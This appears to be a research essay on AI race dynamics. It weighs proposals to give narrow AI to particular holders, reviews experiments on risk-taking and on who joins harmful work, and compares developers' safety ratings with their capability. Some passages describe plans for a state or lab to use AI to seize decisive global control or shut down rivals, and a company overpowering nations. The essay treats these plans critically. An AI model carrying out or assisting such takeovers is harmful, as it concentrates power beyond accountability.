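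Rivals may also react. If B and C cut precautions because they fear A, and their probabilities of catastrophe each rise by a little over 3 percentage points, the benefit is again gone. They might attack A instead. Andrew Critch's forum post *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* discusses an extreme case, in which one developer plans to use safe AI to shut down every other advanced AI project by force. He thinks the arguments for such plans are flawed and that the plans harm the institutions that adopt them. In a later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he explains that a laboratory intending to destroy the world's AI chips would make others very afraid of what it might do.

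A defensive tool is less likely to provoke this reaction, as long as rivals can tell it is defensive. They often can't tell with hacking tools, because people search for flaws in the same way whether they want to repair them or exploit them.

### Using narrow AI to stop superintelligence

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe and that countries are unlikely to agree not to build one. He describes a plan in which the intelligence service of a nuclear power uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over all other states. He thinks the US National Security Agency and the Chinese government are the most likely candidates. The winner then sets up a worldwide surveillance system, which he calls "AI Police", to find anyone doing dangerous AI research. The winner also either bans advanced research or lets it proceed slowly by some safe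 path.

Turchin's main precedent is the machine Alan Turing built to help break Germany's Enigma cipher. It could do only one job, but it gave the Allies a large advantage in information. The Allies could also probably tell that the Axis had nothing as good, because the Axis would otherwise have switched to harder codes. Turchin thinks an intelligence service with superior AI could check its lead in a similar way. This matters because a state that overestimated its lead could start a world war.

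Turchin says he does not recommend the plan and warns that carrying it out could be dangerous and immoral. He would prefer a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, but considers one unlikely unless the world faces an obvious threat, such as an approaching asteroid. Even a successful takeover could lead to a totalitarian world government, or one run by corrupt officials for private gain.

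He also expects any decisive advantage from narrow AI to last no more than a year. In that time the holder would have to subdue the other nuclear powers and start monitoring every capable laboratory. Some kinds of advantage wouldn't help with the monitoring, since a program that can win a nuclear war can't necessarily find a hidden research project.

A short period of exclusive use also helps a developer less if it only wants to stay ahead. Suppose the race between A, B and C lasts three years, and each developer's chance of being first is proportional to its total progress. If A alone has the tool for the first year and all three have it after that, the overall risk is 21.8 percent, only half a percentage point lower than without the tool.

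The plan works only if the holder is both careful and well-intentioned, but a state willing to seize world power is unlikely to be either. Turchin himself thinks such a state would more probably have nationalist or sectarian goals than be trying to prevent superintelligence. He replies that it would still restrict other people's AI projects, because it would have seen how powerful AI can be. These restrictions would protect the state's own power, but its leaders might still underestimate the danger of the AI they went on to build.

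### Tools in place of general systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants developers to build tools rather than general systems, at least for now. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he distinguishes autonomy, generality and high capability. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is highly capable but narrow and easy to control. He thinks systems that combine two of these qualities need great care, and he would ban those that fully combine all three.

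Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by waiting for general AI. AlphaFold, a scientific AI system from DeepMind, needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for the general model GPT-4. Biologists and doctors with such tools could make many of the advances people hope general AI will bring, though some cures would come later. If society waits until general AI is demonstrably safe, almost everyone will still be able to benefit from it, whereas a fatal mistake could not be undone.

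His standard for control is that the developer of a tool that can act on its own should be able to state the probability of a failure and justify the figure, as engineers do in other fields where lives are at stake. Mathematical proof can already guarantee simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will extend this to larger ones.

If every developer built only tools, the race to general AI would stop, and it would matter much less who was ahead. But a narrow, obedient tool for AI research could pass Aguirre's test and still bring the banned system closer by finding better training methods. He acknowledges the related problem that greatly improving one of the three qualities tends to improve the others. His proposal therefore needs to limit what people use tools for, as well as what the tools can do. The caps on computing power he supports would help, but a research tool might find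 ways to do more with less computation.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists

The non-proliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has the more limited goal of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states, the way governments already restrict enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

Controls would first cover advanced AI chips. Sellers would need a licence recording who receives each chip and where it may go next. Inspectors would check that the chips were still where they were supposed to be, and the chips could report their rough location and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. Developers would also protect their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone who has them run the model, and verify customers before giving them access to dangerous capabilities. A virologist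 could get help with pathogen research after showing a legitimate need, but would lose access after trying to misuse it.

Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Whether to limit technologies that favour attackers but can do only local harm is open to debate.

These measures do more to prevent direct harm than to determine who comes first. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that a company could keep its secrets from a rival superpower. Trying to do so could take years and would drive away talented staff, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals. Against rival states, they rely on the threat of sabotage to deter anyone from seeking a monopoly. A developer could therefore keep a tool from a cult and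 still have it stolen by its strongest competitor, which is the case where A and C both have the tool.

Chip controls can slow a rival developer even if it steals a good model. But they slow developers based on their country, regardless of how careful the developers are.

### Five possible holders

The table gives a rough comparison of who might hold a narrow but powerful system.

| Holder | Carefulness | Aims | Security against theft | Accountability | How long exclusivity lasts |
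|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Varies, and outsiders can't easily check | Mainly commercial | Poor against major states | Weak if it uses the system only internally | Until a rival matches or steals it |
| Vetted defenders | Varies between organisations | Mainly protecting their own systems | Fair if the developer keeps the weights | The developer can withdraw access | Short, but perhaps long enough to repair known flaws |
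| One government | Has experience with dangerous technology, but may race | National, or those of the people in office | Better, but not proof against a superpower | Depends on courts, legislators and the press | Rivals have a strong reason to end it |
| Several governments | Members can check one another | Mixed | More places to steal from | To one another, less clearly to the public | Longer if the main rivals belong |
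| Everyone | The least careful user matters most | Every kind | None | Weak, because misuse is hard to trace | None |

A developer that keeps its best AI to itself may be harder to restrain than anyone else who might control a powerful system. The forum post *Could a company overpower nations* describes a company that uses its private AI to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. One remedy is to keep several companies at the same level, but a closer race would leave each of them less time for safety work. In the example, sharing the tool between A and B gives the lowest risk and also prevents either from controlling it alone. That advantage would disappear if A and B then raced each other and cut their precautions.

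Vetted defenders are a better choice for a hacking tool, because most of them aren't trying to build transformative AI. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes "differential access", which means arranging access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. According to the authors' institute, IAPS, this could mean promoting lower-risk capabilities widely while giving medium-risk ones to selected defenders first. But those defenders may include a rival frontier developer. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* lists Google among the first partners in Anthropic's restricted programme. Differential access also offers little guidance on an AI research tool, whose main users are the competing developers.

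IAPS argues that governments should fill the gaps in developers' programmes, partly because governments have classified intelligence about likely attacks. But a government that tries to monopolise advanced AI may provoke others. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a proposal for an American AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They point out that satellites could easily spot its data centres, and that China would not wait quietly for the United States to finish.

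Governments would find it easier to work together to keep a tool from terrorists than to own one jointly. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted anyone else to get them. Neither had to give up its own arsenal to do this. Sharing a tool that could decide who develops powerful AI first would require much more trust. Hendrycks and colleagues report that policymakers have shown less interest in joint international development than in a national project.

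Releasing a tool to everyone leaves the odds in the example unchanged, but it makes direct harm more likely. If each of 100 users independently had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.5 percent. Release is also permanent if the tool is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hendrycks and colleagues would ban the open release of models that match expert virologists.

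For hacking, researchers disagree about whether wide access would help attackers or defenders more. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, expects defenders to benefit more, because AI makes it cheap to repair software and even a small charity could afford an AI that constantly watches its network. Hendrycks and colleagues are more worried about power grids and water systems, whose software may go unrepaired for years or decades. Both could be right at different times. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner, which is a good reason to give defenders access, and help using it, before wider release.

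### Can anyone identify the careful developer?

Since each developer may believe that it is the safest, choosing a careful holder requires someone other than the developers to compare them.

In the example, giving the tool to a developer chosen at random leaves the expected risk almost unchanged, at 22.3 percent. Someone who can identify safer developers more reliably than chance can therefore lower the risk. If the choice is between A and C, it would have to be right about 59 percent of the time to lower the expected risk, because giving the tool to C does more harm than giving it to A does good. If the tool also provoked rivals or was likely to be stolen, being right 59 percent of the time wouldn't be enough.

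It is hard to know whether anyone could meet this standard. Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, discusses the related problem of checking whether developers have paused. Inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and a developer might disguise training a new model as ordinary use of an old one. Carefulness is even harder to verify, because it includes what a developer would do under pressures it hasn't yet faced.

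It is easier to check whether developers follow conditions on using a tool than to judge their character. A government or supplier could keep the tool on its own servers, record how each developer uses it, and withdraw access after a breach. It could let developers search their own systems for flaws but forbid them to use the tool for training new models. These controls would limit the harm from giving access to the wrong developer, though they would not show whether a developer's next general model is safe. If nobody can judge developers well enough, it is better to give tools to defenders outside the race than to speed up whichever developer has the best reputation.

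### The danger of reserving AI for a few

Barak mainly objects that restrictions meant to prevent one disaster may cause another by concentrating power. He fears that only a "chosen few" will be able to use the best systems. Like Davidson, he worries that officials could turn obedient AI against a government's opponents. Courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive branch to adopt AI, which leaves them less able to stop this.

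Secrecy could also make the race worse. In one of Barak's scenarios, a terrorist attack leads the US government to withhold all new models from the public, so the best systems are available only for national security and for research inside AI companies. China responds with its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

He adds that the restricted uses are the most dangerous. He argues that if a model is reliable enough to help run a military or train its successor, its developer should also be able to make it safe for the public. Failures may go unnoticed in a closed setting, whereas millions of outside users would help find them.

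This last argument is only partly convincing. A model can work well for a few trained employees and still be unsafe when a billion people can try to misuse it, and Barak acknowledges that the two settings face different attacks. He would rely heavily on monitoring, because a North Korean spy might risk a refused request but would be more cautious if the request could expose the whole plan. Monitoring works when people use a model through its developer, but not when they can download it and run it in private.

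Barak accepts some restrictions, but he wants them to be narrow and to address specific, measurable risks. He accepts limits on help with biological weapons, for example, because they give people time to develop better defences. A rule that withholds only the dangerous part of a model's knowledge of viruses fits this standard, since the public keeps access to nearly everything else.

His objection is hardest to answer for AI research tools. Developers can use these internally without offering them to customers, so the public may not know how far ahead a company is. Releasing them to everyone would also help careless developers. A better compromise would be to require developers to disclose how much of their research is done by AI, and to give regulators, courts and legislators strong models of their own. Barak supports the second measure, and would extend it to journalists and ordinary citizens.

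## Experiments: do riskier players win, and do less scrupulous people join?

The worry over who leads in AI rests on the claims that competitors who take more risks tend to win and that people with fewer scruples are more willing to do harmful work. Researchers have tested simple versions of both claims by paying volunteers to race each other or to do something most people consider wrong.

### A race between two players

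*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, turns the imitation model of Han and colleagues into a game for people. Each volunteer played a company racing one rival online. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

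Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player who had taken more steps by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

At the end of the race, only the winner or players who tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the volunteer's group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

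The table shows average earnings, in units, for players who make the same move in every round.

| Player's moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum of 10 percent, unsafe play earns more against either kind of rival. At 60 or 90 percent, a player choosing between these two strategies does best by matching the rival. Two players can therefore get stuck with 6.8 units each when both could have had 59.

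As in the basic imitation model, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The loser of the race kept its earnings, and nobody outside the race could be harmed. Volunteers might have taken more care if a setback had hurt someone else, or less if most of the harm had fallen on strangers.

### Why the riskier player won

Winners tended to play unsafe more often than losers. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the data and put the gap at 16 percentage points. This is what a selection effect predicts, but the rules of the game guarantee it. Both players play the same number of rounds, so:

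Steps = number of rounds + ½ × number of unsafe moves

The player who makes more unsafe moves always wins, whatever kind of person they are, because the game has no luck, skill or money that could put a careful player ahead. The gap therefore can't show that bold people tend to win races.

The size of the gap between winners and losers is more informative, because the players themselves decided how differently to behave. Suppose that in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent, winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The winner's risk of a setback would then be 9.6 points higher than the loser's would have been, and 4.8 points above the average of the two. People in that group played unsafe 56 percent of the time, so the average risk was about 34 percent, and selection would have added about 5 points to it. If one player had always played unsafe and the other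 always safe, selection would have added 30 points.

Selection added little because when one of two rivals was often unsafe, the other tended to be too. This link was stronger when the maximum risk was higher.

A player could also win by being only slightly less careful. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who makes a single unsafe move beats one who always plays safe by half a step. The winner's setback risk is only 10 percent, and it can expect about 99 units, whereas two players who always played safe would get 59 each. If real races were decided by such small lapses, the winner would be less careful than its rivals but still fairly careful.

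### What predicted unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main hypotheses before collecting data, so that they couldn't pick whichever result turned out well. The data supported neither. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from each player's second round onward. These findings are exploratory, so a new experiment needs to confirm them.

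| Possible influence on unsafe play | Status | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum risk of 90 percent instead of 60 | Pre-registered | No difference: 56% of moves were unsafe in both groups |
| The player's general taste for risk | Pre-registered | No clear link |
| A maximum risk of 10 percent | Added later | 64% of moves were unsafe |
| The opponent's last move | Exploratory | After an unsafe move, the odds of an unsafe reply were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high |
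| Being behind | Exploratory | More unsafe play in some situations only |
| The player's own first move | Exploratory | After an unsafe start, the odds of later unsafe moves were about 1.2 to 1.3 times as high |

Before the race, volunteers chose one of six gambles as a measure of their taste for risk. The safest paid 28 units for certain, and the riskiest was a coin flip between 2 and 70. Pham and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.015) between this choice and unsafe play.

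That result is evidence against one simple account of selection, in which risk-loving people tend to take the lead in races. If carelessness depends mostly on what a rival has just done, changing the situation would help more than changing who is in charge. However, how people gamble with their own money is weak evidence of how willing they are to endanger others. A test of scruples might have predicted behavior better, especially in a game where other people could get hurt.

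The first-round result is weak evidence of a lasting difference between players. The link is no longer significant at the 5 percent level once the analysis accounts for the opponent's last move and the state of the race. If each person raced several opponents in turn, researchers could see more clearly whether the same people cut corners every time.

The link between a player's choice and the opponent's last move is the most convincing of the exploratory findings, and it makes sense given the earnings above. But it is weaker in the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, where it narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level. That model accounts for some pairs playing unsafe more often than others overall, so some of what looks like copying may be a lasting difference between pairs.

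The evidence about falling behind is less solid than the title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, each step of extra lead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter when both players had just played safe. This result is barely significant at the 5 percent level, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate is that leaders were slightly more likely to play unsafe. In the simpler analyses, which average over these situations, players who were behind didn't play unsafe more often. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that real developers cut corners because they are losing.

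The 10 percent group may not be comparable with the others, because Fernández Domingos and Han added it after seeing the first results and recruited its members later. South Africans made up 69 percent of this group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The analysis adjusts for nationality, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

Every volunteer had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but testing that advice would require a group that developed the same technology alone or for a smaller prize.

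### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues had AI language models play the same race and compared seven of them with 340 of the human volunteers. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. The figures below cover the first five rounds and combine all three risk levels.

| Player | Share of moves that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
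| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. People's play varied far more than most models' did. A computer analysis sorted the races into eleven typical patterns of play. The people's races included all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

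Some models also reacted to risk much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano played safe most of the time whatever the risk.

These differences allow a rough estimate of how much selection would add to risk among more varied competitors. When the maximum risk was 60 percent, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite played unsafe 80 percent of the time and GPT-5-nano 15 percent. If they played each other for nine rounds at those rates, the Gemini model would win by about 12.6 steps to 9.7. Its setback risk would be 48 percent, compared with an average of 29 percent for the two models, so selection would add about 19 percentage points, compared with about 5 among people. But the models might react to each other, and we can't tell how from matches between copies of the same model.

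Longer tests with three to five players show how selection can mislead an observer. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, which looks like fear of falling behind. When its instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it played unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

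Pham and colleagues doubt that being ahead made the leaders reckless. Unsafe moves are faster, so a player that has often made them is more likely to be in the lead. Leaders compared with stragglers at a single moment will therefore look more careless, even if rank has no effect on anyone's next move. Comparing AI companies by their current rank has the same problem.

The study is a poor guide to how people at AI companies behave. Instructions about the executive's attitude to risk could raise a model's unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas a person's measured attitude to risk made almost no difference to how they played. The models also may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension mainly on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the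 time. They call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested.

### Role-play exercises

In a role-play exercise, participants play companies and governments, and can bargain or change their plans in ways that a game with only two choices doesn't allow. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from such games in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025).

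Such exercises are good for discovering possibilities. A player may find a way around an agreement that the agreement's designers hadn't considered, or two teams may make a deal that a simple model rules out. The exercises are much less useful for estimating how often careless developers win, because the organisers decide how much time a precaution takes and how likely a disaster is. If the rules make safety slow, careless teams will tend to lead, just as they must in the two-player race.

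Organisers could learn more about selection by giving the same people different roles. If someone cut precautions only when playing a company that was behind, the role would be the likely cause, whereas character would better explain cutting them in every role. Players may still be bolder than real executives, because they lose nothing in a simulated disaster and executives could die in a real one.

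### Who accepts harmful work

A race can also end badly because of who enters it. Adam Smith suggested in 1776 that opera singers earned so much partly because people looked down on their profession, which kept others from joining. By the same reasoning, an industry that many consider immoral has to pay more, and it attracts the people who object least to its work.

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested both parts of this idea. They first asked people in Switzerland to rate how moral various industries were, and compared the ratings with official wage data. They expected people to consider industries such as weapons manufacturing, the tobacco trade and consumer lending immoral. After adjusting for age, experience, management duties and other differences, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in an industry's perceived immorality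 was associated with 7 to 15 percent higher wages, depending on which industries they included and who rated them.

Other unpleasant features of these jobs might explain the difference, so Schneider and colleagues also created a labour market in a laboratory. They first measured volunteers' scruples with a reporting task. Each volunteer saw the roll of a die and reported a number to another participant, earning more for a higher number. If the other participant trusted a false report, that participant earned nothing and a donation for treating children with malaria shrank.

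The volunteers then competed for work over 15 rounds by naming the wage they would accept. The job was to advise a client, who had to choose one of ten options without knowing what they did. Nine options increased the client's pay and the malaria donation, and the tenth paid nothing and cut the donation by the cost of treating one child. Some volunteers competed to recommend a good option, and others to recommend the bad one while claiming that it would save the most children. Clients followed the advice 84 percent of the time.

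The two jobs took the same effort, but wages for the dishonest one stayed higher throughout. Volunteers with fewer scruples in the die game got more of the work only when it was dishonest. In a separate survey, people with fewer scruples also said they were more willing to work for firms and industries that others considered immoral. The laboratory result is better evidence of cause and effect, and the survey suggests that the pattern also holds outside the laboratory.

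In the first experiment, volunteers had a good reason to refuse the dishonest job, because the position might then stay empty and some bad advice might be prevented. A second experiment removed that reason by fixing the number of people hired, so another volunteer would replace anyone who refused. Whoever took the job could also pay to reduce the harm it did. A person who cared only about results should have been as keen to take this job as a matching one that did good. But scrupulous volunteers still avoided the harmful job, apparently because they didn't want to be part of it.

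Although the harmful job had attracted less scrupulous people, workers in that job chose to reduce its harm more often than workers in the beneficial job chose to increase its benefit. Schneider and colleagues found some evidence that higher pay made people more willing to give up money, and they suggest that some workers may also have wanted to make up for the harm they were doing. Knowing who takes a job is therefore not enough to predict how much harm they will do in it.

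### The excuse that someone else would do it

Someone may have strong scruples and still join a harmful project because they think it will go ahead anyway. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) studied this excuse by offering people money to let mice die. The figures here come from an earlier version by Falk and Szech (2017).

In one part of the experiment, 124 people each decided alone whether to save a healthy mouse or to receive €10 and have it gassed. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. Anyone who agreed to the killing received €10, and if even one person agreed, the group's eight mice all died. The mice were left over from laboratory breeding and would otherwise all have died, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

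Falk and Szech then repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. Each person could keep €10 or let €15 go to the charity. In the groups, if even one person kept the money, the charity lost the whole €120 donation. They also added groups whose members chose in turn and could see earlier choices.

| Selfish choice | Deciding alone | Groups choosing at the same time | Groups choosing in turn |
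|---|---|---|---|
| Taking €10 and letting mice die | 46.0% | 58.6% | Not tested |
| Keeping €10 instead of donating | 39.7% | 58.3% | 72.1% |

Being in a group raised the share of selfish choices by about 13 percentage points with mice and 19 with simultaneous donations, even though a decisive choice in a group would have destroyed eight times as much as one made alone.

Beliefs about the others seem to explain much of the increase. Of the 17 people in the mouse groups who thought that none of the other seven would agree to the killing, only one agreed to it. People might have adjusted their stated beliefs to justify what they had done, but 87 outsiders who predicted the results of the charity experiment gave similar answers. About 18 percent of those who thought their choice couldn't possibly matter still refused the money.

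When the groups made the charity decision a second time, knowing whether someone had already destroyed the donation, selfish choices rose by another 12 to 14 points. Selfish choices barely changed among people who decided alone.

All the mice in the groups died, but the excuse had little to do with that. If eight people each had a 46 percent chance of agreeing, as they did when deciding alone, at least one would agree more than 99 percent of the time, and one was enough, as in the unilateralist's curse. The excuse mainly affected what individuals were willing to do.

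The groups that chose in turn are the closest comparison to AI developers, because companies can often see what their rivals have already released. In those groups, the first person behaved much like someone deciding alone. Once anyone had kept the money, almost nobody after them gave up theirs. If developers behave the same way, the first to abandon a precaution adds its own risk and also gives every later developer an excuse.

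The excuse that one's own choice makes no difference is less accurate in AI than it was in the experiment, where one selfish choice lost the donation whatever the others did. A leading developer might delay the technology by months if it stops, or make it arrive sooner if it continues, so its choice matters even if others carry on. The experiment suggests that people act on this excuse when it is true or when they believe it.

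Falk and colleagues found that being replaceable made people more willing to do harm, while Schneider and colleagues found that scrupulous people still held back when they were replaceable. Both findings can hold because some people change their minds when they become replaceable and others refuse regardless. Publicity may also matter. In the mouse experiment, nobody else learned what a volunteer had earned, but in the labour-market experiment, other participants saw photographs of those who had taken the job. Joining a well-known AI company is closer to the labour-market experiment in this respect.

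### How entry might change AI companies

An invented example shows how sorting could affect AI. Suppose 100 people have the skills to work at frontier developers, and half of them are scrupulous. The developers have 60 jobs and can't tell which applicants are scrupulous. If everyone applies, about half the staff will be scrupulous. If 20 scrupulous people refuse to apply, the developers can still fill every job, but the scrupulous share of the staff falls to about 37.5 percent. If there were 90 jobs instead, ten would stay empty, and the refusals would also slow the work.

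The example assumes that scrupulous people think the work is wrong. In the laboratory, everyone could see that the advice was false and would hurt children. But someone who expects AI to do great good, or thinks it is safer in their own hands, may join because of their scruples. The sorting that Schneider and colleagues found would then be weaker or even reversed, with conscientious people choosing the developer they consider most careful.

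That would widen the differences between developers, but it would also give the careful ones an advantage. If skilled people avoid a company they think is reckless, it has to pay more or accept weaker applicants. Schneider and colleagues mention a 2019 news report that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused Facebook users' data. They also cite research in which firms with better environmental records paid lower wages. A reputation for care might help a developer hire good staff for less and make up for some of the time it spends on precautions.

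The advantage may be small, because a wage premium of 7 to 15 percent adds little to the total costs of a developer that spends most of its money on computing. The advantage would matter more if a few exceptional researchers determined how fast a company advanced and couldn't be persuaded by higher pay.

None of these experiments included the founders and executives who decide how much risk a company takes. Most of the volunteers in the mouse and charity experiments were students choosing whether to accept €10, while a founder can gain billions and needs no one's permission to enter the field. An engineer with few scruples may have little chance to do harm at a company with strict rules. The finding that people in harmful jobs often reduced the harm depended on their freedom to do so, which a company in a hurry may not allow.

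## Observed developers: are the less careful ones ahead?

Games with volunteers can't show which real companies are ahead. Among actual developers in 2026, the two with the best safety ratings were also at or near the front in capability. If carelessness decided who leads, one would expect the opposite. But only a few companies are competing for the lead, and the ratings depend heavily on what those companies choose to publish.

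### Safety ratings and capability

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire. Seven experts shared the work of grading the companies in six areas, including testing for dangerous capabilities, governance, and "existential safety" (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities). The institute averaged their grades into a score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0.

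The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index each combine the results of many capability tests into one number. In November 2026, the AI commentator Zvi reported in his newsletter *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the first index and was three points behind it on the second. Google and Meta had each released a model with excellent benchmark results a month earlier, but Zvi thought in *AI #190* that it was too early to say how good either one was.

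Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral release such models.

| Developer | Overall safety score | Existential safety grade | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | Level with OpenAI on Epoch's index, three points ahead on Artificial Analysis's |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | Level with Anthropic on one index, three points behind on the other |
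| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | Excellent benchmark results in October |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | Excellent benchmark results in October |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Open-weight models, about four months or more behind |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | Open-weight models, about four months or more behind |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No comparable figure |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Open-weight models; none in the top ten of the Arena leaderboard in April |
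| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Open-weight models, about four months or more behind |

The better-rated developers tend to be further ahead. If a higher score goes with a lower probability of catastrophe, the covariance in the selection-effect formula is negative, so selection currently lowers the risk.

A second rating supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, the median was 18 percent, and Cohere, which is not one of the Future of Life Institute's nine companies, came last with 8 percent. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 51 percent, so even Anthropic's policy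 lacked much that its rivals' policies included.

The agreement between the two ratings is weaker support than it looks, because they partly share a source. Stelling and colleagues did their work at SaferAI, a non-profit. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for one of its six areas, although the institute's own experts gave the grades.

### What nine companies can show

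If safety ratings were unrelated to capability, the chance that the two front-runners would also be the two best-rated of nine companies would be 1 in 36. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because striking patterns are easy to find after seeing the data, and a single strong release could change who is in front. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a serious chance of being first, their safety and capability rankings would match exactly by luck one time in six.

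A more precise capability score for every company wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose the correlation between safety and capability across nine companies were 0.7, which most researchers would call strong. The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.93, so the true relationship could be anywhere from almost nonexistent to very strong.

The differences among the leaders are also small compared with those across the whole table. Anthropic's score is 0.65 points from Google DeepMind's and 2.33 points from Mistral's. In the two-team race model with fixed levels of care, the selection effect grew roughly with the square of the gap in care. If the score measured care directly, the selection effect in a race between Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be about a thirteenth of that in a race between Anthropic and Mistral.

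Differences in care between developers must also last if they are to affect who eventually wins. The top three kept their order between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, although OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C. Lower down, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Half a year is too short to show whether the leaders would stay careful if they fell behind.

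The institute looked mainly for companies that had released the most capable models, so a developer too cautious to release anything would not qualify. If caution has already put some developers out of contention, the table omits them and can't show this kind of harmful selection. A better test would start with every company that set out to build general AI ten years ago and compare how the careful ones and the rest fared.

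### Money, disclosure and documents

Money could explain much of the pattern. A rich company can buy more computing power, hire safety researchers, pay outside testers and employ people to write long policies. It may therefore lead in both capability and safety even if each precaution slows it down.

The reason for the pattern matters for predicting what happens next, though it doesn't change the size of the selection effect today. If money is keeping careful companies ahead despite their precautions, an equally rich company that skipped the precautions could overtake them.

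Meta and xAI have also had enormous sums to spend, yet both score well below the top three, so money alone doesn't make a company careful. Neither had taken a clear lead by late 2026, which is some evidence that spending heavily and taking fewer precautions isn't enough to get ahead. But two cases aren't conclusive, because both companies may have lagged for other reasons, such as a later start or trouble keeping researchers.

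Talent is also hard to separate from safety. The sorting experiments suggest that a reputation for care can attract conscientious people, and if some of them are also exceptional engineers, the company moves faster. But a company may instead have started with the best engineers and hired its safety researchers later. The ratings look the same in both cases, but care helped the company get ahead only in the first.

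Disclosure is a more serious problem, because it affects the score directly. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire are also the five with the highest scores. If answering were unrelated to the ranking, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also earns credit, since engagement with the questionnaire is one of the index's 37 indicators.

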